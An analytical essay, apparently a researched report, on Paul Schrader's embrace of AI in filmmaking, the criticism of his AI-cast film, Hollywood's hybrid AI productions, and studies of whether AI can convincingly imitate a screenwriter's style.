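Bunch stated the same idea as a general rule: "Intentionality is all artists have." His main example was *Day of the Dead* (1985), for which the effects artist Tom Savini did the makeup for crowds of zombies. Savini's team spent hours on the zombies at the front and less time on those in the middle, and gave those at the back simple masks. Bunch argued that AI could not supply a thousand front-row zombies even if the pictures were good enough, because it would replace the creator's idea with "some artificial average".

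The example partly weakens Bunch's argument. Savini decided that the back row didn't deserve much thought, which is close to what Schrader says about extras. If a cheap mask counts as an artistic choice because somebody chose to use it, then so might a generated zombie that a director approved. Bunch could answer that someone still made the mask for this film. But little intention went into it, and few viewers have complained.

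Directors also delegate all the time. They don't sew the costumes or play the parts, and a good actor often does something the director had not imagined. So the rule can't require the director to make every choice, but a more defensible version would require that some person make each one. An actor who pauses before a line has a reason for it, even if nobody asked for the pause, whereas a video generator that produces the same pause has followed patterns in its training material.

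Schrader's best answer is his earlier comparison of AI filmmaking to writing a novel, which No Film School's *Screenwriter Paul Schrader Makes a Shocking AI Claim* also covered. If he really sculpted the emotion on a face himself, more of the film would come from him than on an ordinary set, where the actor supplies the expression. To rebut this, Bunch would have to show why a sculpted expression contains less intention than a filmed one.

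But this answer fits only some of what Schrader does with AI. In the keynote's main experiment, he typed a request and received a finished treatment in seconds, which is the opposite of sculpting. In January 2025 he had asked why writers should search for months for an idea when AI can supply one in seconds. Far Out's writer replied, "Maybe because that's what being a writer is." Schrader can fairly say that choosing among ideas and reworking them is also writing. Whether a film is still his depends on how much of it he chooses himself, and *Three Guns at Dawn* may give critics a concrete case to argue about.

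Bunch's second objection was about how artists learn. As a boy, Scorsese drew his own storyboards. He copied newspaper comic strips and soon found himself using close-ups as they did. Bunch thinks this slow process may be how someone becomes a filmmaker like Scorsese, and that a beginner who generates storyboards would miss it. This is a good point about beginners, but it applies less to Scorsese at 83, who said the software lets him show his designers and cinematographer more clearly what he already has in mind, or to Schrader, who learned to write long ago.

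### The value of a famous speaker

The legitimacy argument is about the keynote more than any film. AI companies want filmmakers to see their products as normal, and praise from a respected director helps. The conference's co-founder Mike Gioia had called much the same aim "legitimizing AI." To an artist who thinks the technology harms the profession, Schrader did some damage just by accepting the invitation.

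Critics directed their most forceful objections at Scorsese. In TheWrap's *Boots Riley Dresses Down Martin Scorsese for Endorsing AI Company* (2026), Riley complained that a trillion dollars of spending on generative AI has not changed film yet. He suggested that Scorsese had received a "gang of money", according to The A.V. Club's *Boots Riley, other artists light up Scorsese for his new AI deal*. Unlike Scorsese, Schrader was giving a talk, not advising a company. Far Out's writer made no such distinction and called it "wrong, full stop" to speak up for a technology that threatens the whole profession.

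Schrader's reply to his critics, from September, was "You can scream 'Stop AI' all you want, but you can't stop it." People can still influence how studios use AI without stopping it, as the unions did with the contract limits of 2023 and 2026. A famous filmmaker who says resistance is pointless might make such limits a little harder to win, so his speech could matter even if nobody can stop AI.

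Schrader was also an odd person to promote AI. He called it a monster, described its best imitation of him as second-rate, and told young filmmakers that his own path was closed to them. Listeners could have left more alarmed than before. That may still help the companies sell software, because some people had come to the conference out of fear of being left behind.

### Who bears the cost

*Far Out* argued that directors like Schrader and Scorsese can be enthusiastic about AI because other people will suffer the consequences. They made their reputations decades ago and won't lose work to it. Younger artists will have to compete with AI and will also face suspicion that they used it, which extends Parsons's worry to films that contain no AI. If David Lynch had made *Blue Velvet* in 2026, *Far Out* suggested, people would have wondered whether a machine had hallucinated it.

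The article doesn't mention the keynote, but Schrader had all but confirmed the article's argument there when he said that he didn't have much to fear and that his younger listeners couldn't ride into the sunset. His jokes about extras were also about real people, and he made clear what he expected to happen without explaining why it was fair.

In September Schrader was blunter about jobs ("gone, babe") and, in the Playlist interview, a little kinder. People were upset, he said, "and I can understand why". He expected musicians to suffer first and then actors. These forecasts don't settle who should bear the loss. Someone can believe a job will disappear and still want a studio to compensate the people who did it, or at least avoid speeding up the loss of the job. The jobs also had not gone yet, since Schrader himself was about to shoot a film with human actors.

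The strongest defence of *Three Guns at Dawn*, which Schrader only hinted at, is that the film had already been abandoned. If nobody would finance it with actors, an AI version takes no existing job from anyone and may give some work to editors, designers and whoever runs the software. This argument holds for a single script, but it becomes less convincing if producers start to give up on human casts sooner because they know they have an alternative. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell which films really couldn't have been made with actors, because a company that could have raised a modest budget for unknown actors could make the same claim as Schrader.

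Schrader told *MovieMaker* that he could have found Black performers, but not bankable ones. A producer who needs stars to raise a large budget can sometimes make the film for less money with unknown actors. Schrader hasn't said in his published explanations whether he tried this. If he didn't, the people who lost most from his decision were unknown actors who might have gladly played a corrupt cop for him.

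### The power to refuse a role

Donaldson made this argument most clearly, and it arose only with the film. She was disgusted by the sequence of events Schrader described: he sent out a script, Black actors turned it down, and his solution was "to erase their autonomy in favour of AI". Until now, if nobody would play a part, the writer had to change it, persuade somebody or give up. Actors have used this power to refuse parts as a way to get better roles, and it matters especially when, as here, a white writer is describing Black characters.

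An actor can refuse a part but normally can't stop the film. Nobody has to appear in *Three Guns at Dawn*, but if one star says no, a producer may offer the part to another. Animators can draw whomever they like, and Schrader, who already compares AI filmmaking to writing a novel, could point out that novelists don't need a performer's consent for their villains.

The comparison with novels leaves out where synthetic actors come from. A novelist creates a character from words, while a video generator learns how people look and move from recordings of them. If those recordings included films featuring the actors who rejected the script, the finished character could be partly based on their performances. They would then have contributed to a role they had refused, without pay or any way to prove it. Animation is a closer parallel, but animated characters usually have human voices, and voice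 actors can also refuse a role.

The strength of each criticism depends on which of Schrader's explanations is true. If Black actors rejected the script because of how it portrayed Black people, then AI let him ignore a judgement he might have learned from, and Donaldson's objection is serious. If he merely lacked three stars, as he later said, we can infer little about the script from the actors' refusal, and the complaint about lost jobs is more relevant. The clarification helped him answer the charge of overriding Black actors, but in making it he admitted that there were people willing to do the work.

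## The middle position: AI with human performers

Most speakers at AI on the Lot wanted AI to change how crews make films while people continued to write, direct and act in them. They shared neither Schrader's forecast nor his critics' hostility. Albert Cheng, who holds this view, runs AI Studios, a division that Amazon MGM Studios started in autumn 2025. Schrader attributed Cheng's doubts about synthetic stars to fear. Cheng opened the conference the day before Schrader's keynote.

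### Cheng's reasons

*Albert Cheng Leads Amazon Push to Use AI for Movies, TV Shows* quotes Cheng as saying that films and shows have become so expensive that a studio struggles to make more of them or "to take great risk". In Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026), he said Amazon could make five movies on its usual budget for one. After the conference, he said in *Amazon’s AI boss on the primacy of humans in a changing Hollywood* that AI could bring a show down to between half and almost a fifth of its usual cost. He wants to spend the savings on more and riskier programmes for Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service.

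He still wants people involved because he thinks the software can't do their part. AI is "very good at mimicking", he said in the British trade magazine Broadcast, but won't replace authentic human creativity. In the June interview he added, "It's just a technology, it can't make decisions." Schrader similarly argued that AI only combines, but he thinks a filmmaker can make the decisions and let AI supply the actor.

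Cheng's other reason is legal. American copyright protects only work with a human author, so anyone might be free to copy a film generated entirely by software. He told Axios that Amazon would "always use human writers, actors, directors", partly because it needs "human inputs in all parts of the creative process" to protect its copyright.

This is ordinary commercial caution. Cheng was describing only Amazon's plans, so his position doesn't contradict Schrader's prediction about what somebody will do. Cheng's reasons concern cost, quality and ownership, not whether audiences would pay to see a synthetic star.

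### What Amazon has made this way

The division's main product is Project Nara, a set of tools that connects AI agents to programs animators and effects artists already use, such as Maya and Blender. According to Creative Tech Orbit's *Amazon Exec Advocates for “AI Assisted” Tax Incentives, Reveals Greenlit Projects*, Amazon trained it on material the studio already owned. Nara also records what people contributed, and Amazon could use those records to support a copyright claim.

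Amazon gave test users eight weeks to produce an animated short, then approved three of the projects as children's series: *Cupcake & Friends*, *Love, Diana Music Hunters* and *Punky Duck*. Jorge Gutierrez, who created *Punky Duck*, said he was used to spending two years on a pilot, but this show was approved after two months, according to Newswav's *Amazon MGM backs AI-created kids’ series*. He told the conference that "the secret sauce is humans". Two days later, after an online backlash, he withdrew and apologised, saying he had meant to showcase the artists driving the technology.

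All three series are animated, so they provide little evidence about AI with actors on screen. *The Old Stories: Moses*, the series with Ben Kingsley, is a better test. Jon Erwin filmed all three episodes, with AI-generated scenery, in one week on the Culver City lot, according to Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs*. In 1926 Cecil B. DeMille hired hundreds of workers to build Jerusalem on the same lot.

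Erwin's company has since developed a method in which actors perform without a green screen or motion-capture suits. AI adds the surroundings within minutes, so the director can check the result and shoot another take. eNCA's *A once wary Hollywood slowly warms to AI* (2026) reported in July that the first feature made this way, *Young Washington*, had grossed over $40 million, twice its production budget. Cinemas keep a large share of ticket sales, and the production budget excludes marketing, so the film may not have made a profit by then. Still, its ticket sales are decent evidence that people will pay to watch human actors in a generated world.

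Other companies use AI more quietly. Netflix's co-chief executive Ted Sarandos said that month that the company had used generative AI on roughly 300 titles, mostly after filming. But eNCA noted that Paramount, Universal, Sony, Disney and Warner Bros had officially held back from using AI.

### Contracts, prompts and new jobs

Lori McCreary, who runs the production company Revelations Entertainment, told the conference that asking writers whether they used AI "isn't even the right question anymore", because ordinary software now includes it. Kay reported that McCreary wants industry-wide standards and contracts that state whether and how somebody used AI. A writer or producer could enforce such a contract clause, unlike Cheng's promise to keep people at the centre, which is a statement of intent. McCreary also expects owners of films and characters to earn regular fees by licensing material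 to AI developers, even something as small as the way a character moves.

Nik Kleverov of the studio Native Foreign is directing *Critterz*, a family film that mixes AI and animation. He said many of the usual steps in storytelling remain and "you still have to have humans in the loop". His company logs every prompt to show that its staff never asked for an existing title. The log is useful, but it can't show what the model learned from. Schrader's example of Clint Eastwood, which didn't use the actor's name, also suggests that a description may be enough to generate somebody else's property.

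Human involvement couldn't keep Kleverov's film, *Critterz*, on schedule after OpenAI shut down its video generator, Sora. The film missed its planned Cannes debut while the producers looked for another AI partner. They now plan to release it in early 2027, according to Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026).

Albie Hecht, a former president of film and television at Nickelodeon, was the most optimistic about jobs. He said that people had feared 3D and computer graphics too, and that both had created jobs. AI could help animators who can't build a digital character (modeling) or give it a skeleton to move (rigging). He said he was hiring, but he also told people to learn AI "before it uses you as a tool". As the creator of *Love, Diana Music Hunters*, Hecht was one of the people Amazon had paid to use AI. If every animator can rig a character with AI,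 rigging specialists may have less work.

The producer Cary Woods made a similar historical argument in November. In *Hollywood’s AI debate risks forgetting great stories still matter*, Woods (2026) pointed out that sound, digital cameras and computer graphics had not removed the need for creative vision. This is true, but a technology can preserve the director's role and still do serious harm to other workers, as sound did when it ended the jobs of thousands of musicians who had accompanied silent films.

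### Where to draw the line

The director Eliza McNitt values AI because it helps her communicate with her crew, but she does not use it to replace actors. At TheGrill, TheWrap's business conference, she said of her own AI-assisted work that "the actors you see in the film are all human". *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions* (Loving, 2026) also reported that she wants to see less of the synthetic actress Tilly Norwood. The article's headline included a proposal to "unplug" Norwood.

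Martin Scorsese gives much the same reason for advising Black Forest Labs, whose software he endorsed for storyboards. This is one of the milder uses of AI in film, since the audience never sees the storyboards and the actors' work doesn't change, though storyboard artists might disagree.

Kathleen Kennedy, the producer and former president of Lucasfilm, has helped develop a different position. She and Susan Ruskin, dean of the American Film Institute, began holding private talks in November 2023 among filmmakers, actors, studio executives and technology companies. Rushfield (2026), who took part, described the talks in *First Look*. In August 2026, a larger meeting of 120 people produced the group's first public document, *Human Generative Workflows*.

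The group wants Hollywood to stop treating all AI as one thing. A summary by Magpie lists three categories:

- **Utility techniques** solve technical problems, such as removing noise from a picture.
- **Human generative workflows** give artists detailed control. They train models on their own original work, use them inside professional software and revise the results piece by piece.
- **Machine-generative material** comes from prompts alone and takes the place of human work, whether a voice, a performance or a story.

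The group believes that copyright covers utility techniques and human generative workflows but probably not machine-generative material. It proposes using these categories in contracts and credits, so that negotiators ask who controlled the software and how. Its example is Connie He's animated short *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, for which people trained custom models on original art and made the decisions behind every frame. The treatment Schrader read aloud is machine-generative by this standard.

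As Magpie pointed out, filmmakers won't be the ones to decide what the law protects. The framework also has a gap for actors, because human control doesn't require a human performance. If Schrader did sculpt the emotion on a synthetic face, frame by frame, with a model trained on his own material, that would look like a human generative workflow even though the film had no actor. McNitt's rule excludes such a film, but Kennedy's framework, at least as summarised, might admit it.

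### The budget of *Bitcoin*

Ryan Kavanaugh, a producer whose company Acme AI & FX is making *Bitcoin*, said at the conference that AI had cut the film's budget from $150 million to $70 million. Doug Liman directed the thriller, which is about the search for the cryptocurrency's inventor. The cast includes Casey Affleck, Gal Gadot and Pete Davidson.

TheWrap's *Inside Doug Liman's $70 Million AI-Made Movie* describes how Liman shot a script with about 200 locations, from Antarctica to Las Vegas, entirely in a former car showroom in London. The shoot took 20 days. The actors wore real costumes and moved among a few plain stairs and platforms, surrounded by grey screens. The production designer's team drew and modelled the sets in the usual way, then used AI to turn the images into finished backgrounds. AI also supplies the lighting. This saved on travel, set construction, most of a lighting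 department and the hours a cast normally spends waiting between shots.

Kavanaugh told the conference that $40 million of the budget was "below the line", the industry's term for crew, equipment, sets and other production costs. That leaves about $30 million for the writer, director, producers and leading actors. If they would have cost the same on an ordinary shoot, AI cut the below-the-line costs by two-thirds, from $120 million to $40 million.

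The starting figure is doubtful, though. In March, Kavanaugh had told TheWrap that a conventional version would cost over $300 million, twice what he said at the conference in May. No Film School's *Doug Liman Just Shot a $70M AI Thriller in a Gray Box* doubted that a thriller about a journalist could cost so much, and asked whether the film was partly a demonstration meant to sell Acme's services. A producer without AI would probably have cut most of the 200 locations. That smaller film is the realistic comparison, and it might have cost no more than $70 million. In that case, AI would have made the film look bigger without lowering its cost.

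At Cannes, the sales company sold the film in a few territories, but several distributors told Kay that the price was high and they wanted to see it finished first. Distributors often buy films in advance based on the script, the cast and the director's earlier work, but waiting was sensible here because most of what would surround the actors didn't exist yet and there was no earlier film of this kind to judge by. A buyer who had heard how much AI saved might also have wondered why the price was so high.

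Liman had planned 30 weeks of post-production with 55 AI artists, which would have lasted until about the end of October. On 1 September the film was still unreleased and Gadot said she hadn't seen a single shot, according to The A.V. Club's *Gal Gadot would be "out of the game completely"*. It apparently still hadn't been released by early December, so nobody outside the production could say whether the cheaper method had worked.

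The film also shows how much an actor's protection can depend on fame. The producers say they won't alter the performances, but *Gal Godot Starring in Heavily AI-Generated Movie About the Glories of Bitcoin* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that an earlier British casting call had warned that AI might "adjust" some of them. Gadot said her lawyers spent six months on a contract that kept AI away from her acting, and that the actors' union asked them for advice. Few of the other 106 cast members could have afforded that much legal work.

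### A gentler name for job losses

The A.V. Club said *Bitcoin* used AI strictly to replace workers such as set and lighting crews. This is a harsh but accurate summary of what Gadot had said in the film's defence. The production did employ 154 crew members in addition to the AI artists, a number TheWrap considered normal for an independent film. A blockbuster can employ thousands.

Cheng answers that smaller crews will make more productions, so "your job totals are actually going to be bigger". But the number of jobs may rise while the total amount of work falls. Suppose a series that used to employ a technician for three months now needs one for only a week. A technician who works on five such series has five jobs instead of one, but five weeks of work instead of thirteen.

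Cheng wants to make more shows with "the same amount of money". If some of that money now pays for computing, total wages can grow only if Amazon saves even more on things like travel and materials. It might, since location shoots are expensive, but Cheng hasn't published figures that would show it. He is also asking for tax incentives for AI-assisted productions with small crews, arguing that they could bring filming back to Los Angeles. Legislators might reasonably ask how many weeks of work these productions would provide, as well as how many jobs.

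Jeffrey Katzenberg, the former head of DreamWorks, has urged artists to negotiate consent, credit and pay. Lang (2026) observed in *Katzenberg On AI In Animation, Artist Jobs, And Compensation* that Katzenberg left the question of displaced jobs mostly unanswered. Such bargaining helps people who have something to license, such as a face or a drawing style, but does little for an electrician whom the production no longer needs.

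### What would keep actors in the film

Schrader regards the hybrid as a stage on the way to films without actors. The *Bitcoin* budget supports that view, though he didn't make this argument. By Kavanaugh's figures, the writer, director, producers and stars would have received a fifth of a $150 million budget, but they receive more than two-fifths of the $70 million one. As AI reduces other costs, producers will notice the cost of actors more.

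Copyright is a weaker safeguard than Cheng implies. It requires human authorship, which a writer, director and editor can supply without an actor. A studio might have trouble protecting a synthetic star's face, but it would probably own the copyright to much of the film. Awards offer some protection, since the Academy will consider only acting "demonstrably performed by humans", according to Duke University. That rule matters for a prestige drama but hardly at all for a cheap thriller. Union contracts also restrict replacing actors, at least for the companies that sign them.

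Hybrids could survive for two other reasons even if generating a performance became nearly free. Famous actors bring in money as well as costing it, and *Bitcoin* would have been much harder to sell at Cannes without Affleck and Gadot. Actors also work quickly. Liman filmed the whole cast in 20 days, while the AI work was due to take 30 weeks. An actor can try a line five ways in a few minutes and suggest a sixth, whereas somebody working with a synthetic face has to request and judge each version. If that stays slow, hiring an actor could remain the cheaper way to get a good performance. Neither advantage helps much with a small part for an unknown performer, where nobody buys a ticket for the name and the first acceptable version is good enough.

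## Whether ChatGPT can write a convincing Schrader script

When Schrader predicted that ChatGPT would soon write first-rate Schrader scripts, he did not distinguish between four abilities: coming up with an idea he would want to film, imitating his style, sustaining a screenplay of about a hundred pages, and inventing something nobody had done before. A program could be good at ideas and still write a script that becomes incoherent by page 60.

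The keynote mostly tested the story idea, since a treatment contains little of the dialogue and stage direction that show a screenwriter's style. No published account mentions Schrader reading from a finished screenplay, and a request for a story in his own style can't show whether ChatGPT can write anything new. In a January 2025 post quoted in JoBlo's *Paul Schrader supports writers using AI to get ideas*, he suggested asking for a 90-page script about a firefighter who has lost a child and must save another, and added, "I just did." This shows that he asked for a script, but not whether it was good.

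### Ten ideas and a BMW

Schrader described a longer experiment in an interview that The Guardian published on 21 November 2026. According to Singh, in *Paul Schrader, the Man Who Wrote Taxi Driver*, Schrader asked an AI for ten ideas for a Paul Schrader film. He rated five good, and three equal to what he could have thought of himself. He chose one, and the AI divided it into three acts and then into more than 40 scenes. He then asked for the opening, which showed a house at night, a BMW parked outside, and a break in the clouds that established how the car was lit. "I got scared," he said. "I walked away from the table."

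This was probably a separate experiment from the one in the keynote. In May he described asking for one idea and getting one treatment, which he called second-rate and read out with some amusement. By November he was describing ten ideas, rated three of them equal to his own, and was frightened. It could still be the same experiment, since the Meade County Messenger mentioned that he had explored possible scenes for the keynote story, and he may have left the other nine ideas out of his talk. His higher rating is a small sign that the software improved if the experiments were separate, but if they were the same, only his opinion changed.

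Singh attributes the fright to how concise the stage direction was. A screenwriter has to make a director, a cinematographer and a production designer picture the same thing, and an extra adjective can get in the way. The direction stopped about where Schrader would have stopped, which makes it better evidence of an imitated style than the treatment was, but it is only one sentence. LiFO wrote that Schrader had recognised his own voice in an AI-written script, whereas Singh describes an outline and an opening scene. A 40-scene outline is a plan for a screenplay, and much of the difficulty lies in writing the scenes.

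### Three out of ten

Suppose that each idea independently has a 30% chance of being as good as Schrader's own. The chance that three ideas all fail is 0.7³, or about 34%, so three tries produce at least one success about 66% of the time. With ten tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%. Software that fails 70% of the time can therefore give an impressive example to almost anyone who asks for ten ideas. The keynote treatment may have been such an example, since the accounts don't give the number of attempts that came before it.

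The 30% is a rough estimate. If the true rate were one in five, a list of ten would still contain three or more successes about a third of the time, but three tries would produce at least one success only about half the time. The ideas probably aren't independent either. A chatbot's earlier items in a list influence the later ones, which may help it avoid repetition. But if all its ideas share some weakness, they will tend to fail together, and asking for more will help less than the calculation suggests.

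A producer needn't mind the bad ideas as long as somebody can recognise the good ones. Schrader did that in this experiment, but somebody with worse taste might have developed one of the five ideas he didn't like.

His ratings are also weak evidence because he knew where every idea came from. He had been praising ChatGPT in public for almost two years, so he may have rated its work generously, or he may have been hard on it, as writers often are with their imitators. He also compared the ideas with what he *might* have thought of, not with ideas he actually had. An author who develops the idea he rates highest will tend to pick one he has overrated.

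Someone could run a fairer test cheaply by asking experienced script readers to rank ten AI ideas, ten from writers paid to imitate Schrader and ten from his old notebooks, all retyped in the same format. The readers would be better judges than Schrader, who would recognise the ideas from his notebooks.

### What blind readers preferred

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a test much like this on prose in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They recruited 28 writers from leading American master's programmes in creative writing and paid them $75 for each excerpt of up to 450 words imitating one of 50 prize-winning authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The writers had no deadline and received 20 samples of the author's work, a description of the style, and detailed instructions for the content.

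Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) got the same instructions. In this method, called prompting, the model reads the samples along with the request, without any change to its internal numbers. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned ChatGPT, which means they changed those numbers by training it further on the author's complete works. The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. For each pair, they chose which excerpt was closer to the author's style and which was better written. No writer judged their own work.

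The results, as odds ratios, were as follows. A figure above 1 favours the AI and a figure below 1 favours the human imitator.

| Readers | AI method | Closer to the author's style | Better written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained writers | Prompting | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| General readers | Prompting | 1.06 | 1.82 |
| Trained writers | Fine-tuning | 8.16 | 1.87 |
| General readers | Fine-tuning | 16.65 | 5.42 |

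Trained writers picked the AI about 74% of the time, or nearly three times as often as the human. The odds ratio of 8.16 is larger because it divides the AI's odds (74 to 26) by the human's (26 to 74). On quality, trained writers chose the fine-tuned AI about 58% of the time, and general readers chose it about 70% of the time.

As far as anyone has reported, Schrader only prompted ChatGPT. The trained writers' opinion of prompted writing is close to the one he gave in May, that an expert can tell that something is second-rate. General readers were already content with the prompted version, although they barely agreed about which excerpts were better. So a script could disappoint Schrader and still satisfy many viewers.

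The fine-tuning result is the best support for "soon enough". The fine-tuned AI beat the human imitators on style for 29 of the 30 authors and on quality for 28. An AI detector flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones, partly because fine-tuning removed many of the clichés. Authors with more published work weren't noticeably easier to imitate. The computing cost a median of $81 per author for enough raw text to fill a novel, so a company with access to Schrader's screenplays could afford to try. That figure excludes the human work of turning the text into a novel.

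But the AI beat people imitating Atwood, not Atwood herself. To be first-rate Schrader, a script would have to compare well with Schrader's own work, and the 28 writers were at most promising newcomers doing a small job for $75. The researchers also told everyone what should happen in each passage, so the experiment provides little evidence about who has better ideas.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports that 28 expert judges preferred human writing in 82.7% of cases when the AI was prompted, but preferred the AI's writing in 62% of cases after it was fine-tuned. In interviews afterwards, writers who found they had preferred the AI's work described something like an identity crisis and lost confidence in their own judgement. Schrader walking away from the table fits this rather well. The study has the same number of writers and authors as the 2025 study,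 so the experiments probably overlap and shouldn't count as independent confirmations. Better independent support comes from a New York Times quiz that Chakrabarty and colleagues cite, in which more than 86,000 readers compared passages and 54% preferred the AI's.

All three models in the 2025 study are now old. A current model may write much better from a prompt alone, so the trained writers' low opinion of prompted text doesn't reliably indicate what Schrader would get today.

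### From forty scenes to a screenplay

Schrader's films depend most on how slowly the hero goes wrong, and a 450-word imitation doesn't test that. Each page of a full script might sound like Schrader even if the hero changes too early or not at all.

A longer script is also more likely to contain mistakes. Suppose each of 40 scenes has a 2% chance of contradicting an earlier one or omitting something the plot needs. The chance of a script with no such mistakes is 0.98⁴⁰, or about 45%. The 2% is only illustrative, and a writer can fix mistakes afterwards if someone notices them.

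Schrader's procedure of working from idea to acts to scenes to pages is a sensible way to reduce this risk. Mirowski and colleagues built a very similar method into Dramatron, a 2023 system. *Comparative Study of Large Language Models on Chinese Film Script Continuation* (2026) credits Dramatron with better-structured scripts, and cites other work from 2023 in which models had trouble staying consistent over a long script. Models have improved a lot since then and can now take in a whole screenplay at once, so those failures prove little about models in 2026.

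Tests of complete scripts are rare. *RARE* (2026), a paper on training AI for open-ended writing, surveys the field and gives Dramatron as its example of professionals judging whole scripts. The 2025 tests it lists use excerpts and continuations, and the 2026 tests cover scripts together with the videos made from them. Even *Beyond Direct Generation* (2025), which had more than 20 professional television writers score the results, used 32 separate scenes from four series.

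*Skill Training with Corruption and Reconstruction Loop* (2026) provides the most useful recent test. It had Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 adapt novels into episodes of short drama, using a library of writing skills developed on twenty other novels. Five readers each compared 15 AI episodes with human-written versions. They preferred the human script in 47 of the 75 comparisons and the AI script in 21, and the other 7 were apparently ties. Without the skill library, the AI lost by a wider margin. Readers commented that the AI scripts sometimes had less emotional intensity than the human ones at key moments, which would be a serious weakness in an imitation of Schrader.

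One of the five readers was a professional screenwriter, and she preferred the AI version in 9 of her 15 pairs. The other four chose it in 12 of 60. In the prose study, by contrast, the experts were harder to please than the other readers. One screenwriter is too few to show that professionals in general would agree with her.

The novels also supplied the plots. Sonnet 4.6 had to turn an existing story into scenes, which is roughly what remained after Schrader's AI produced its outline. On this evidence, a current model can write episodes that a professional sometimes prefers, but most readers still choose the human version. A feature-length script in Schrader's manner would be harder, because it has to build slowly and leave things out.

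### Whether AI can pick the good ones

If software produces hundreds of ideas, a studio will be tempted to let software choose among them too. Schrader thinks software can do this, since he prefers AI coverage and AI script notes to human ones. No Film School tried AI coverage and found it poor. One report rated the writer's own script above *Schindler's List*. According to the site, Variety also found that human readers were better and that the AI was far too generous.

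Schrader had complained that human readers feel pressure to please whoever is paying, but an AI reader that likes everything has the same fault. Such a reader would also defeat the purpose of asking for ten ideas, because the three good ones are valuable only if somebody can tell them from the other seven.

Automatic scoring has done better on narrower questions. *CML-Bench* (2025) scores film scripts for coherent dialogue, consistent characters and reasonable plots. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the average ratings of ten people, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The script excerpts came from only five films, though, and a script can meet all three criteria without being good. A good script can also have a protagonist who behaves unreasonably, as Travis Bickle does in Schrader's *Taxi Driver*.

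### "It combines" and the question of newness

Schrader's claim that AI has to fetch its ideas from where they already exist is misleading. A language model doesn't keep a store of ideas to fetch from, and it can write a sentence or a plot that nobody has written before. His experiments couldn't show whether such a plot would be new in a way that matters, because he always asked for more of something that already existed.

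Splice Today's *AI Will Own Hollywood* (2025) makes the sceptical case, though it accepts that AI can produce a moody, guilt-ridden Schrader idea because Hollywood already works from templates. Schrader says in the article that he could write a *CSI* episode after watching a dozen to "catch the template". But the article argues that ChatGPT couldn't have produced Dušan Makavejev's *Sweet Movie* or Kenneth Anger's *Scorpio Rising*, because those films reject patterns.

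The examples are well chosen, but they set a standard that almost every screenwriter fails to meet, including Schrader, who has said he builds on a formula. The fact that these films broke the patterns of their time also doesn't show that software that learns patterns can't break them. Anger's film combined bikers, occult images and pop songs, and the writer's own description lists old things in a new arrangement. A program could propose a thousand such arrangements, but the hard part would be knowing which one was worth filming.

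Measures of originality are still crude. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) describes an experiment by Ilinykh and colleagues in which people and five AI models, including Claude 4.5 and ChatGPT, wrote stories for the same sequences of film images. The human stories were more coherent overall. They also had substantially higher perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts each next word. The paper suggests that the higher perplexity may support the intuition that human writing is more original.

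Higher perplexity might indicate originality, but a page of random words would score higher still. Language models also did the measuring, so they were likely to find text by other language models more predictable. The human stories were both less predictable and more coherent, which is at least consistent with more original work.

Similarity among many users' scripts could be a bigger problem than the quality of any one script. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite earlier research in which writers who relied on generative AI produced less varied work as a group. Schrader saw ten ideas, but if a thousand screenwriters make the same request, a development executive may receive many stories about lonely medical-debt collectors, and the first few will look much more original than they are.

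### Had it read his scripts?

ChatGPT may have drawn on its training or on a web search, and Schrader could have checked which by repeating the request with web search off. If the imitation stayed just as good, the knowledge came from training, but the training text could have included the scripts or only what critics wrote about them. To find out, he would need to test whether the model could complete lines from a script that nobody quotes.

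Some AI companies have trained on books without permission. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that federal judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had acquired at least five million books from one pirate library and two million from another. Several of Schrader's screenplays have been published as books, so some developer quite possibly has them. However, the finding concerns Anthropic, not OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT.

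Including an author's work in a model's general training data is also not enough to make the model write like that author. The training data for the prompted models in the prose experiment probably included many of the 50 authors, and the models were given 20 samples, yet the trained writers disliked the results. Their judgment changed only when a model was further trained on a single author. So Schrader's claims that ChatGPT had read everything and that it wrote in his tongue need separate evidence.

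### Who owns a style

American copyright protects an author's expression but not their style. Anyone may write about a tormented man who keeps a diary in a bare room. Copying Travis Bickle's monologues would likely infringe, and following the plot and characters of one film closely enough might too. From what Schrader read out, *The Collection Agency* shares a style and some themes with his films, so he would have little to sue over.

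Training is more contentious because a developer has to copy the works to train on them, whatever the software later produces. Companies defend this copying as fair use, an exception that American courts decide by weighing four factors. The most important here is the effect on the market for the original. An author doesn't infringe copyright just by writing a novel that competes with the books they grew up reading. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that AI is different because "humans read; AI systems copy".

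In 2025 two federal judges in California ruled mostly for the companies. Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic then agreed to a $1.5 billion settlement. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, brought by 13 authors, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta but accepted the theory of market dilution. Under this theory, AI trained on romance novels could harm their authors by flooding the market with cheap competitors, even if none copied a line. The US Copyright Office has taken a similar view, while calling it "uncharted territory". Neither ruling binds other judges, so a screenwriter with better evidence of lost sales might win.

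Chhabria guessed that famous authors with a distinctive style had less to fear than newcomers, whom AI books could crowd out before anyone noticed them. Chakrabarty and colleagues disagree because readers in their study preferred AI imitations of such famous authors. But those readers didn't know they were choosing AI writing. People who buy a Schrader script usually want his name on the film, and often want him to direct it, so Chhabria is probably right about him, though the staff writers of *NCIS* don't have this protection.

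The same researchers think a general model has a reasonable claim to fair use, but that fine-tuning a model on one author's books to imitate that author should not count as fair use. They also suggest that general models refuse requests for work in a named author's style, as some already do. Under that rule, ChatGPT would have refused Schrader's request for a Schrader film, unless it had a way to recognise him. He could have avoided the refusal by describing the lonely man and leaving out his own name, as he proposed to do with Clint Eastwood.

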